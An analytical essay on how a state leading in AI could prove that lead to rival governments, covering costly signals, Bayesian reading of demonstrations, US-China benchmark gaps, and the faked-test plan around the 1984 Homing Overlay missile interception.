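# How a state that leads in AI could prove its lead to rival governments

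## What has to be proved, and why stating it is not enough

A state's AI lead is the gap between its best AI capability and a rival's. Analysts measure it by comparing scores on the same tasks, or by estimating how many months ago the leader's models were as good as the follower's are today. The United States has led China on most published measures since 2023. In both countries, the capability belongs mainly to companies: OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States, and DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba and Z.ai in China.

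A government with such a lead may want to use it to deter its rival from doing something, to coerce the rival into changing course (which scholars of bargaining call compellence), or just to get better terms in talks about AI itself. All three depend on what the rival believes. A weapon the rival has never heard of cannot deter it from starting a war, even if the weapon would help to win one. It is therefore useful for the leading state to stage a demonstration, a deliberate act or disclosure that raises the rival's estimate of what the state can do. An announcement alone is not enough, because a state without a lead could make the same one just as easily.

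### Capability and resolve

A threat works only if the rival believes that the state can carry it out (capability) and that it is willing to (resolve). In a crude model, these beliefs are probabilities that multiply. If the rival puts 0.2 on the capability and 0.6 on the resolve, it should put the probability of the threatened harm at 0.12. Persuading it that the state's resolve is total would raise that only to 0.2, while persuading it that the capability is nearly certain, at 0.9, would raise it to 0.54. The numbers are invented, and the two beliefs are surely not independent (a state is more willing to use what it knows will work), but the example shows why a state gains little by working on the belief the rival doubts less.

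Much of the scholarship on coercion deals with cases in which a state's strength is obvious but its will to use it is in doubt. In *Costly Signals, Coercion, and the Use of Force in U.S. Foreign Policy*, the political scientist Todd Sechser discusses Libya in 2011, where U.S. threats failed even though the United States was vastly stronger. On his account, Muammar Gaddafi knew that the United States would not bear the burden of a ground occupation, and President Obama had publicly ruled out ground troops. With AI, rivals may well doubt the strength instead. A rival government can readily assume that the leading state would exploit a large advantage, yet still suspect that the advantage is small or was invented for marketing.

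### What costly signals can carry

The standard remedy for cheap talk is the costly signal, an act that a state without the claimed quality would find too expensive or impossible to imitate. The idea owes its formal statement to economics. In a 1973 paper on the job market, Michael Spence considered employers who cannot observe how able an applicant is. A degree can inform them even if it teaches nothing, provided that able people get through it at a lower cost than the less able. A signal separates the honest from the bluffers when

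cost to a sender who has the quality < gain from being believed < cost to a sender who lacks it.

Thomas Schelling had made a similar argument about threats in 1966. If making a threat carries some cost or risk, less serious states will refrain, so a threat is evidence that the state making it is serious. James Fearon argued in the 1990s that states have private information about their capabilities as well as their resolve, and reasons to misrepresent both. He also distinguished two kinds of costly signal. A state can sink costs, which it bears immediately whatever happens later, or tie its hands, so that it bears costs only if it backs down, typically through the anger of its own public (audience costs).

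*Decoding Intentions*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applies this theory to AI and describes four kinds of cost. A government ties its hands by making a public commitment that would be damaging to break, such as a promise to test and evaluate AI models. Sunk costs come at the start, as with large investments in testing facilities. Installment costs come in the future, and CSET's examples are sustained verification of AI systems and accounting tools for the chips in data centres. Reducible costs also come at the start, but the government can offset them over time depending on what it does next, as with investment in models that are easier to interpret.

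The brief is about intentions, and most of its examples show governments and companies committing to some form of caution. Its scheme only partly fits capability. A public promise commits a government because breaking it would hurt, but boasting publicly about a secret model doesn't make the model any better, and a government is penalised for exaggerating only if somebody finds out. Sunk costs are slightly better evidence. A state that has spent hundreds of billions on data centres has bought an input to capability, though the programme could as easily fail as succeed. Chip accounting may be the most useful item on the list for proving capability, since a rival that could count the working chips could put at least a loose upper limit on what the other side can train.

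The deeper difference is that observers cannot inspect a preference and have to infer resolve from what a state is prepared to sacrifice, whereas a capability can produce results that they can see. The right-hand term in Spence's inequality then no longer measures a sacrifice, because a state that lacks the capability cannot perform the act at all unless it can fake it. It therefore matters far less what the sender gave up than whether anything other than the claimed capability could have produced the result. Robert Jervis calls such evidence an index, which observers believe because they think the sender was unable to manipulate it.

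Research on military signals gives this some support. In *Hand-Tying through Military Signals in Crisis Bargaining*, Post and Sechser used new data on coercive threats to study why mobilising forces in a crisis makes compellent threats more effective. They concluded that mobilisation probably works by shifting the local balance of power rather than through the political effects of a visible commitment. If they are right, much of the effect of a signal that many theorists read as proof of resolve comes from changing what the sender can do on the spot.

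The evidence that cost itself makes a signal credible is also weaker than the theory's reputation suggests. In *Cheap Threats*, Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain argued that American threats lost force after the Cold War because war had become cheap for the United States. Across her 19 cases, the success rate fell from 55% during the Cold War to 25% afterward. Sechser disputes three of the Cold War successes, and without them the earlier rate drops to 27%.

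### Five claims inside one

"We lead in AI" sounds like a single claim. It contains at least five, and they get harder to prove as they go on:

1. A system with the capability exists.
2. It performs at a stated level.
3. The rival has no equal.
4. The gap will last.
5. The state can convert the gap into military, economic or political power.

Suppose the leading state says it has an AI that can take over a company's computer network without human help. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) use a public test of roughly this ability. The test is a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones", with about 20 machines and a 32-step attack path that would take a human expert around 20 hours. They tested Moonshot's new model on it in July 2026, and *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*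 (2026) gives the results alongside those of American models.

To prove that such a system exists, the state needs a record of one complete run and evidence that an AI did the work. Kimi K3 also completed the network, but in only one of ten attempts, while the strongest American models completed it in six and seven of ten. A recording of a single success would look much the same for all of them. To prove how well its system performs, the state therefore needs to run repeated trials under fixed conditions, and the rival has to believe that it is seeing the failures too.

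A state that claims to lead must show that its rival has no equal model. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, and the most capable American models reached step 28.5. In a separate test of writing attacks on browser software, the American models achieved the most severe outcome, running code of their own choosing on the target, in 20 of 41 tasks on average, and Kimi K3 did so in none. These gaps are wide, but they are only between models that evaluators could obtain. If a Chinese ministry had a better model that it kept secret, the results would not include it, so the rival government may know better than the state making the claim whether it is true.

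A test result is only weak evidence of whether the gap will last. GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model for cyber work in June 2026, reached step 11 on average, and Kimi K3 reached step 17 a month later. (Open-weight models are ones whose trained parameters anyone can download.) The two models come from different companies, so the jump can't be extrapolated as a growth rate. But it was enough for UK AISI and CAISI to remark that solving this network is "no longer exclusive" to a small set of models.

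Conversion is even further from being proved. The simulated network has no active defenders or defensive software, attackers face no penalty for setting off alarms, and its builders deliberately included a workable route through it. To turn the capability into power, a state would need it to work against important, defended targets before the rival repaired their weaknesses, and would need a use for whatever it stole or disabled. Ten perfect runs out of ten would establish almost none of this. By contrast, a state that had visibly won something with its AI would have gone a long way towards proving that the system exists, provided the rival credited the AI and not the state's human experts.

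### Why AI is hard to show

A rival can photograph a warship, count its launch tubes and follow it across an ocean, and can track a missile test by radar from launch to impact. An AI model, by contrast, is a very large file of numbers. An analyst can learn something about a data centre's electricity and cooling from a satellite picture, but not whether the model inside is better than last year's. Outsiders can observe the output, but they then have to work out whether a model, a team of specialists or stolen information produced it.

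The AI companies that own the models are a problem as well. CSET notes that their motives may differ from those of the states where they are based, and one obvious motive is to attract customers and investors. According to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, an essay on a model from Z.ai, many companies buy training data aimed at whichever benchmarks they are behind on. The essay accepts the resulting scores as genuine and calls the practice an industry standard. For a foreign analyst, this is nearly as much of a problem as fraud, because a model that scores well on a test it was trained for may not do as well on other work.

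Rivals also cannot check each other's models equally well. Chinese companies release most of their best models openly, so any government can run them on its own machines, but the leading American models are closed. For the Kimi K3 comparison, the evaluators switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure the most they could do. The public versions keep those safeguards on, so an analyst in Beijing who tried to repeat the test might find that the model refused the task, and would have to take the American figure on trust.

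Facts about who leads in AI also go out of date faster than facts about warships. ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI, China closes the technology* (2026) reports that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi K3 third in the world shortly after its release in July 2026. By mid-September it ranked ninth.

### How large the gap is, and by whose measure

Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many benchmarks into a single Epoch Capabilities Index. Every model at the top of that index since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Epoch AI also finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have lagged the best closed ones by four months on average. This second figure is easy to mistake for an update of the first, but it is at most a proxy for the national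 gap, because American companies publish some open models and Chinese companies keep some closed.

On the index, the open models were 8 points behind, roughly the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The uncertainty in the scores is about as large as that gap. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6, with an interval of 148.4 to 159.3. GPT-5.5 Pro came out three days later and scored 159.4, with an interval of 155.8 to 167.5.

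The US government has its own estimate. CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro and put it about eight months behind the American frontier, counting only models that are public. The method comes from the statistics of school examinations. Each model i has an ability θᵢ, each task j has a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

The fitting procedure finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best match the table of results. On CAISI's scale, a model that is 200 points ahead of another has three times the odds of solving a given task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260, so GPT-5.5's odds were about twelve times as high.

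On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, however, the model matched American ones only about two months old. Both sets of figures can be accurate, because the gap nearly vanishes on some published tests and is wide on tests that a developer could not easily have prepared for. V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 each scored 96% on a public university mathematics competition. But V4 Pro scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78% on PortBench, a programming test that CAISI built and keeps private, and 46% to 79% on a semi-private set of abstract puzzles. CAISI says that it committed to its suite before seeing results, which is the right precaution. But it is hardly a neutral party. Its parent agency, NIST, describes it as a key element in efforts to "secure and advance American leadership in AI", so a Chinese official could reasonably be wary of its eight-month estimate.

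On cyber tasks alone, the gap looks smaller. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) quotes UK AISI as saying that recent open models from Z.ai and DeepSeek are 4 to 7 months behind closed ones, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, and that the lag is somewhat longer on extended attacks. American officials have tended to give ranges. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, said the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China" (quoted in 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*). Industry leaders and policymakers took comfort in estimates of six to 12 months, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026).

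That headline appeared the day after Moonshot released Kimi K3, which had beaten the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI in a ranking of front-end coding. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* reports that Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, likewise titled a report "China has caught up in frontier AI". Within a week of the release, UK AISI and CAISI published their finding that the same model was far behind at breaking into computer systems. The word "lead" is used for both skills, even though a model can be level with its rivals at designing web pages and well behind them at writing exploits.

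Figures from the autumn of 2026 disagree even about whether the US lead over China is growing or shrinking. On October 5, Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research service, put the lead at 3%, down from about 9% in May and 15% earlier in the year, according to The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains*. Four days later, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, reported the same 3% as the lowest on record. The Bloomberg figure rests on one benchmark, LiveBench, where DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model 83.4. When scores are near the maximum of 100, comparing them by percentage makes the trailing model look closer. DeepSeek's model lost 18.9 points and Anthropic's 16.6, so DeepSeek's lost about 14% more. Only three of the top 15 models on that benchmark were Chinese.

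The lag in months has not shrunk in the same way. In late 2026, 80,000 Hours wrote that China's best models scored about as well as American ones had six and a half months earlier. At the end of November, Ahmed (2026) projected in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models may fall behind by up to nine months, and named export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training one model on another's outputs) among the pressures on Chinese labs.

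Better evaluation results might not convince even the leader's own citizens. Qian writes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that Chinese models have consistently trailed American ones in evaluations over the past year, yet people in Washington still believe that China is catching up or winning. Qian attributes much of this to people mistaking inputs and ambitions for capability. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but electricity does not make up for the advanced chips that its companies lack. There is also no agreement on how large a lead would be enough for the United States to slow its own development. Qian asked people in Washington, and none of them seemed to have a clear answer.

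## How a rival government decides whether to believe a demonstration

Officials who watch a foreign AI system do something impressive have to ask how likely they would have been to see the same thing if the state's claim were false. If a state without the capability could have staged much the same demonstration, they have learned little from it.

### Updating by likelihood ratio

Bayes' rule turns this comparison into arithmetic. Write C for the claim and E for what the rival observes. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing E if C is true, divided by the probability of seeing E if C is false. Then

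odds on C after seeing E = odds on C before × P(E | C) / P(E | not C).

(A probability p corresponds to odds of p / (1 − p), so 20% is odds of 0.25 and 50% is odds of 1.)

Suppose an analyst in the rival's defence ministry thinks there is a 20% chance that the leading state has an AI able to break into well-defended networks on its own. The leading state then releases a recording of an AI doing so. The analyst estimates that a state with such a system would produce a recording like this 90% of the time, and that a state without one could still produce it 30% of the time through some trick. The recording is therefore three times as likely if the claim is true, which raises her odds from 0.25 to 0.75. That is a probability of 43%, so she still thinks the claim is more likely false than true.

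Now suppose that the AI breaks into a network that her own ministry built, while her colleagues watch the traffic. She thinks a state with the system would again succeed 90% of the time, and a state without it only 3%. The ratio is 30, so her odds rise to 7.5 to 1 and her belief to 88%.

Nearly all of that gain comes from making false demonstrations rare. A more polished recording would have helped little, since even raising the 90% to 100% would have moved the analyst only from 43% to 45%.

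Failed attempts are also evidence. If the analyst knows that the leading state tried and failed to make the recording, the ratio is 10/70 and her belief falls from 20% to about 3%. The state therefore has a strong reason to rehearse in private and release only what worked. Because the analyst knows this, she should err on the high side when she estimates how often a state without the capability could produce a good recording.

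### The other explanations

The 30% in the example covers every way of producing the recording without the capability. A sceptical analyst will probably think of five: a hidden human team, selected successes, a prepared target, inside information and commercial exaggeration. She might give them 12, 9, 5, 2 and 2 percentage points respectively. These numbers are also invented, but they illustrate what the leading state gains as it rules out each explanation in turn.

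| Ruled out so far | Chance of seeing E if the claim is false | Likelihood ratio | Belief, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 3 | 43% |
| Hidden human team | 18% | 5 | 56% |
| Also selected successes | 9% | 10 | 71% |
| Also a prepared target | 4% | 22.5 | 85% |
| Also inside information | 2% | 45 | 92% |

Ruling out the most plausible trick, and nothing else, leaves the analyst only slightly better than undecided.

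Hidden experts could do the work themselves or take over from the AI at the hard points. A fast result is some evidence against this. The simulated corporate network that UK AISI and CAISI use would take a human expert around 20 hours, so a single hidden expert could not finish it in one hour during the demonstration. But a team could have worked through the same network the week before and scripted the attack. To rule that out, the witnesses would have to change the network on the morning of the test.

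A state that selects its successes shows a real run but doesn't reveal how many others failed. Kimi K3 completed that network in one of ten attempts. If its true success rate is 10%, 22 attempts would give it about a 90% chance of at least one complete run (1 − 0.9²² ≈ 0.90). A state with that model could therefore release a recording of a complete run about as reliably as a state that made a single attempt with a model that succeeds nine times in ten.

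A prepared target is one that the demonstrators have made easier than a real opponent would. In tests of the system that protects the United States from long-range missiles, for example, the defence receives "reference data", a list of how each object in the test should look in flight (Union of Concerned Scientists, 2019). The software then compares the sensor readings with this list. A real attacker would not hand over such a list, although spies might supply part of one. In a cyber demonstration, a prepared target would be a network whose weak points the AI's operators already knew.

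A demonstration can also rely on information from outside the test. An agent in the target organisation may have passed on a password, or the model's training data may have contained the solution to a supposedly open problem.

Companies with something to sell and officials who want a programme to go well can exaggerate its success without conspiring. Fox News' *GAO* reports on a 1997 test of a missile-defence sensor built by Boeing and TRW. Congress's investigators, the General Accounting Office (GAO), concluded that the Pentagon, the two contractors and a review team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had all exaggerated the test's success. The university team's involvement suggests that a rival should stay sceptical even when the leading state has brought in outside reviewers.

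### Five tests of credibility

A rival government can judge a demonstration by asking whether it is hard to fake, whether the result can be attributed to AI, whether the rival can check it for itself, whether it shows ability beyond the one task, and whether it reflects what the state can do now.

Choosing a harder task is the obvious way to make a demonstration hard to fake by any trick. *Signaling strength with handicaps* (2022) formalizes this idea for military power. In its model of crisis bargaining, a strong state can reduce the risk of war by deliberately making its forces less effective, without lowering its demands, because stronger states fight better with a handicap than weaker ones do. An AI demonstration could use the same advantage. Suppose the leading state lets the rival pick the target an hour beforehand, and this cuts its own chance of success from 90% to 60% but cuts an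 impostor's from 30% to 5%. The leading state would then be 12 times as likely to succeed as an impostor, up from 3 times, and a success would raise the rival analyst's confidence that the capability is real from 20% to 75%. A failure would also lower her confidence less, to about 10% instead of 3%, because she would know that even a genuine system often fails under such conditions.

Proof that an AI did the work rules out a human team as the explanation, along with some kinds of inside information. This proof matters less to a rival worried about the security of its networks, which are vulnerable whoever is breaking in. But if the leading state claims it can carry out a thousand such break-ins at once without a thousand experts, the demonstration supports that claim only if an AI did the work.

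When a rival government checks a result with its own people and instruments, it does not have to trust the leading state's account of how many attempts there were or how the target was set up. A test in which the rival picks the task is therefore more convincing than a much more spectacular one picked by the leading state.

Even an honest demonstration may not prove that a state's lead is as broad or as current as it claims, because a state with a narrower or older advantage could produce the same result. For instance, an analyst who had seen only DeepSeek V4 Pro's mathematics score would have badly misjudged how far it was behind GPT-5.5. Models also slip down the rankings within months, so even a good demonstration supports a claim about a lead for only a short time.

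### Signals, indices and shows of strength

Jervis distinguished signals from indices in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970). A signal, such as a diplomatic note or a formal warning, gets its meaning from an understanding between sender and receiver, and a dishonest state can send one as easily as an honest one. An observer who trusts an index believes that P(E | not C), as defined above, is close to zero.

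That belief can be wrong, and Jervis stressed that senders have a reason to make it wrong. Once a state knows which evidence its rival trusts, it can try to manufacture that evidence. If Chinese analysts judged American training runs by the power consumption of data centres, an American agency could raise consumption by running machines on useless work. An index is most reliable when the sender doesn't know that anyone is reading it, but a state that stages a demonstration knows its rival is watching. The leading state chooses what to show, so the rival has to look for the parts of the demonstration that the state could not have arranged.

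Montgomery (2019) argues in *Signals of strength* that states may need to demonstrate their military strength because outsiders can find it hard to gauge. Until a state has made its capabilities credible, it may be unable to deter rivals or reassure allies. He says most scholars have given little thought to such demonstrations, and typically assume that states hide or play down their capabilities, advertise them only for prestige, or use demonstrations to communicate their interests and resolve. His argument implies that demonstrations are most useful where strength is hard to see by other means, which is truer of AI models than of most weapons.

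States also demonstrate their abilities unintentionally. According to an essay in War on the Rocks written after an American withdrawal, optimists about U.S. credibility may underestimate how much past operations influence judgements of future performance. If that is right, a rival will judge a showcase partly by whether the last system the leading state praised did what its makers had promised.

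### The Homing Overlay Experiment

In 1983 the US Army prepared to fake a missile interception to deceive the Soviet Union. In 1984 it carried out a real interception in the same series of tests.

Until then, American missile-defence interceptors had carried nuclear warheads, because they could not get close enough to destroy an incoming missile without them. The Homing Overlay Experiment tested interceptors meant to destroy a missile by collision alone. The Eagle's *The Homing Overlay Experiment* (2007), a history in an Army magazine, describes the tests. A missile carrying a mock warhead took off from Vandenberg Air Force Base in California. Radar at Kwajalein Atoll, in the central Pacific, detected it, and about 20 minutes into its flight the Army launched the interceptor. Above the atmosphere, the interceptor's computer aimed a cooled infrared sensor, identified the warhead among the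 objects in view and steered towards it. Just before impact, the interceptor opened a 13-foot net of metal spokes.

The United States flew four missile defence tests in 1983 and 1984. In March 1983, soon after the first flight, President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, which critics called Star Wars, and this gave Moscow more reason to watch the rest. GAO's *Ballistic Missile Defense* (1994) confirms that the Defense Department planned to make near misses look like hits, to influence Soviet views of American missile defences. According to Stars and Stripes' *Star wars tests allegedly rigged to deceive soviets* (1994), technicians loaded the target with explosives and a sensor so that it would blow up even if the interceptor missed. The planners also hoped to affect arms control talks and Soviet spending on countermeasures.

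The plan covered the first two tests but did not affect the outcome of either. Stars and Stripes reports that in the first three flights the interceptors missed by too much to fool anyone, though GAO found that the department had dropped the plan before the third. The explosives could have helped only if the interceptor had already found the warhead and come close to it, which was most of what the Army was trying to prove. The plan would therefore have exaggerated a capability the Army partly had, and I suspect a staged AI demonstration would usually do the same.

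On June 10, 1984, the fourth interceptor hit its target more than 100 nautical miles above the Pacific, at a closing speed of over four miles per second. The Press' *Success in U.S. missile tests* (1984) reported officials' claim that the interceptor's sensor could detect heat equivalent to a human body's from more than 1,600 km away against the cold of space. The Pentagon did not disclose that it had made the target more visible in infrared. GAO thought the enhancement reasonable, because the engineers were uncertain how well the sensor would perform. But the collision would have looked the same whether the sensor could find an ordinary Soviet warhead or only an unusually bright one, so the hit was much better evidence that the guidance worked than that the system would work in a war.

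Nine years later, in August 1993, the New York Times quoted four unnamed former Reagan administration officials as saying that the programme had rigged the fourth test. The Los Angeles Times' *Congress, Soviets Fooled on ‘Star Wars,’ Paper Says* reports their claim that a programme to feed the Soviets "half-truths and lies" had also misled Congress and helped persuade it to spend more. *Reagan's great lie in the sky* (Usborne, 1993) adds that a radio beacon on the target had supposedly guided the interceptor in. One of the officials, a Pentagon scientist, said that another failure could have cost the programme hundreds of millions of dollars in congressional funding.

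Caspar Weinberger, defence secretary at the time, called the idea of a deception programme "quite absurd". William Inglis, the civilian test director, agreed that there had been beacons but said they were only for tracking the missiles safely from the ground. Eugene Fox, a retired general who had commanded the Army's missile-defence organisation, insisted that the hit was genuine (*Hasty Judgment on Star Wars Test*, The Christian Science Monitor, 1993).

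GAO's findings supported parts of both accounts. Despite what Weinberger said, there had been a deception programme, and the department had never told Congress about it or about the enhanced target. But the test data were consistent with a collision, and GAO concluded that the collision, not an explosive charge, had destroyed the target. The records showed that the interceptor had steered by its own infrared sensor. The Eagle quotes the investigators as saying that the interceptor had no receiver for the beacon's signal, and that a beacon of that type could not have provided final guidance anyway. Some of the deception hardware was still on the target, but it did not interfere with the interceptor. GAO concluded that the Army and the department had not misrepresented the experiment's performance.

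GAO did not set out to determine whether any of this fooled Moscow. The officials who spoke in 1993 claimed that the wider deception had helped push the Soviet Union into spending tens of billions of dollars on countermeasures. Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, said that a senior Russian legislator had told him, "You accelerated our catastrophe by about five years." Both claims come from people who had worked for the administration, and McFarlane had asked the Russian about American security policy, particularly the Strategic Defense Initiative, but not about these tests. Neither claim can be evidence that faked interceptions work, because the faked interception never happened in this experiment. Soviet observers who followed the tests would have seen three failures and one real hit.

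### What a known deception costs

Before the inquiry reported, Senator David Pryor warned the defence secretary that if the allegations held up, confidence in the department's test results "would be non-existent". The earlier example suggests that a state caught planning to fake one demonstration would lose most, but not all, of the value of a later honest one. The analyst in that example gave a state without the capability a 3% chance of passing the test on her ministry's network. If she learns that the leading state planned to fake an earlier demonstration, she might decide that there is a 20% chance it has found a way to fake this one too. The chance of a false success then rises to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.03, or about 22%. The same honest demonstration that would have raised her confidence in the state's capability from 20% to 88% now raises it only to 50%.

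Events after 1994 are consistent with this. Pryor was not satisfied by GAO's report and said he remained convinced that the enhancements to the fourth target were part of a pattern of deception. In 2000, The Nation's *Star Wars II* repeated as fact the beacon story that GAO had rejected, and predicted that the next missile-defence test "will almost certainly be rigged". The Army's own history did little to help, because it leaves out the deception plan that GAO had confirmed while criticising newspapers for ignoring GAO's conclusions.

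The missile-defence programme also gave critics other reasons to doubt its tests. GAO's *Strategic Defense Initiative*, from 1992, examined seven flight tests, five of which the programme had called successful, and found that it had described some results of four of them inaccurately. Commentary in the Bangor Daily News called a later interception rigged because the target had carried a beacon that helped the interceptor find it. By that account, the Pentagon first concealed the beacon, then defended it by saying that a key radar did not exist yet. The 1993 accusers had wrongly alleged this kind of help in an earlier test. Engineers might well accept the reason for using it in the later one, but the initial secrecy made it look like fraud.

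One deception plan does not explain all this distrust, since most of these critics opposed missile defence on other grounds and might have disbelieved the tests regardless. There is less evidence of how Russian officials reacted, and it concerns American attempts to understate a capability rather than exaggerate it. *Two-Way Deception Traffic on the Road to Theater High Altitude Area Defense* (Mitchell, 1997) describes efforts to play down a new system that would have broken the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences if it could stop long-range missiles. In 1994, American officials told senior members of the Russian parliament in secret briefings that a government-sponsored study had shown the system could not do this. In 1995, they told them that the study had no official validity. Mitchell, a severe critic of the programme, reports that the Russians came away more confused and suspicious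 than before. A state that exaggerates some capabilities and understates others makes both its claims and its denials less useful as evidence.

### Biases in the rival government

Bayes' rule assumes an analyst who applies it fairly, and even fair analysts will disagree if they start with different estimates of how likely the claim is to be true. After a demonstration with a likelihood ratio of 30, an analyst who began at 5% ends at 61%, and one who began at 50% ends at 97%. Their disagreement should shrink as more good evidence comes in, though how much a second demonstration adds depends on whether it shares the first one's weaknesses.

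A harder problem arises when an analyst's prior belief affects her estimate of the ratio itself. If she is sure that the leading state has no such system, she may treat each new success as proof that the state is better at cheating than she had thought. She raises her estimate of the probability of a false success every time, so nothing the state does can change her mind. Jervis argued in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) that decision-makers commonly fit new information to their existing beliefs. This is often sensible, since most surprising reports are wrong, but it makes a real surprise hard to recognise.

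Experiments on signals of resolve and reassurance have found something similar. In *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* (2018), Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon put a hypothetical dispute to 89 current and former members of the Israeli parliament. Public threats and military mobilisation both raised the members' estimates of a state's resolve, as the theory of costly signals predicts. But members differed in how credible they found the signals, and the differences followed their general outlook on foreign policy more than their military or political experience. Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun's *The Price of Peace* (2020) used two survey experiments with the American public on the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. Reassuring signals most changed the views of people who needed reassurance least, so opinion became more divided. Both studies concern what a state is willing to do,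 and *The Price of Peace* did not test officials. It is a reasonable guess that officials would read evidence about AI capability in the same way.

Different parts of a government also look at different evidence. Keren Yarhi-Milo calls this selective attention in *Knowing the Adversary* (2014), which examines British judgements of Nazi Germany's intentions in the 1930s and American judgements of the Soviet Union's under Carter and Reagan. She found that political leaders relied heavily on vivid information, above all their impressions from meeting foreign leaders, and on their own theories of how the adversary behaved. Intelligence organisations relied on what they had the expertise to monitor, especially the adversary's military forces. An AI demonstration could easily divide a rival government in the same way. A president might be convinced after watching a system work for an hour, while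 the technical services wanted logs and repeated trials. Services that have spent decades counting missiles may also give too much weight to chips and data centres because they can count them.

The people who assess a demonstration may also have their own reasons to doubt or believe it. The head of a national AI programme who has told the leadership that the country is level with its rival has a motive to dismiss any foreign demonstration as a trick. An agency that wants a bigger budget has a motive to accept it as real. The Nation describes a case of the second kind in Washington. In 1998 a commission sought by Republican supporters of missile defence reported that a country such as North Korea, with enough foreign help, could build a missile able to reach the United States within five years of deciding to. That was a third to a half of the warning time in the CIA's estimates. The next month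 North Korea tested a two-stage missile, and the furore helped to speed up American spending on missile defence. Joseph Cirincione of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, told Congress that the commission's backers had used its report to shift intelligence assessments from likely developments to worst cases. The Nation was campaigning against missile defence, but on the facts it gives, a single test had a large effect because an influential group was ready to believe it.

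Rivals can therefore believe too much as well as too little, and American officials believed too much of what the Soviets boasted about their missiles in the late 1950s. Experience in intelligence work does not seem to protect much against either error. A reader's comment on Schneier (2016), in *DARPA Document*, quotes a study, published by the Pentagon's research agency in 1973, of how analysts had judged captured enemy war plans. The analysts treated four of five genuine plans as forgeries and accepted all five deceptive ones. Someone tossing a coin would do that badly about one time in a hundred. Ten plans are a small sample and may not have been typical, but analysts might plausibly do worse than chance because a deceiver designs a false plan to fit what the other side already expects, while a genuine plan need not fit those expectations. The same could be true of AI demonstrations, in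 which case a rival should be most careful with the ones that confirm what it already believed about the leading state.

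## How governments have received AI capability claims since 2023

Companies have made nearly all the public claims about AI capability since 2023. None of these claims was a state's attempt to convince a rival, but they are still the best available evidence of how such an attempt might go, because foreign officials had to decide what to believe about systems they mostly could not inspect.

### GPT-4 and the warnings of 2023

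In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4 and reported that it had scored in about the top 10% on a simulated bar exam. The company kept the model's size and training methods secret, but any subscriber could test it themselves, so few people had to take its general ability on trust. The exam ranking was less reliable because, as Eric Martínez pointed out in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (2024), the comparison group included many people retaking the exam after failing. He estimated that GPT-4 scored at about the 48th percentile among those who passed.

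In March 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, called for a six-month pause in training systems stronger than GPT-4. In May the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In November, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in England that acknowledged the possibility of catastrophic harm. China gave up almost nothing by signing, so its signature is little evidence of what Chinese officials believed. The United States had tightened its limits on chip exports in October, which cost American companies sales. But the first version of those limits dates from October 2022, before ChatGPT was released, so GPT-4 can't have been what persuaded American officials that AI mattered.

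### DeepSeek R1

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 and claimed that it performed about as well as o1, OpenAI's best publicly available model for long chains of reasoning. R1 was an open-weight model, so researchers abroad could run it on their own machines and count its failures, and many did so within days. In these tests, DeepSeek could not have picked out only the successes or had people secretly write the answers. Soon few people seriously disputed that the model worked.

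DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the earlier model from which it made R1, gives a training cost of $5.6 million. DeepSeek reached that figure by pricing 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips at a rental rate of $2 an hour, and said that it left out earlier research and experiments. SAN's *The US is winning the AI race* repeats the popular claim, based on this figure, that DeepSeek built R1 in two months for less than $6 million. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, estimated that the company's servers had cost more than $1 billion. That estimate is compatible with DeepSeek's figure because it covers the purchase of the equipment, not the notional rent for a single training run.

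Downloading the model could not settle the question, because a finished model contains no record of the chip-hours that went into it. An outsider could at least check that the figure was possible. Training a model of this type takes roughly

operations = 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters active at each step and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. For V3, N was 37 billion and D was 14.8 trillion, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Spread over 2.788 million chip-hours, that is some 330 trillion operations per second per chip, around a third of the H800's standard rated speed. Engineers would find that believable. But only N can be read off the published model. An analyst had to take D and the chip-hours from DeepSeek, and a company that had used three times as many chips could have printed the same table.

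On January 27, 2025, Nvidia's shares fell by 17%, cutting its market value by nearly $600 billion. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) credits DeepSeek's R1 model with upending stock markets by proving that Chinese models could challenge American ones. Investors were probably reacting at least as much to the claimed training cost, which nobody could verify, as to the model's publicly testable performance. If leading models are cheap to train, developers might need fewer Nvidia chips.

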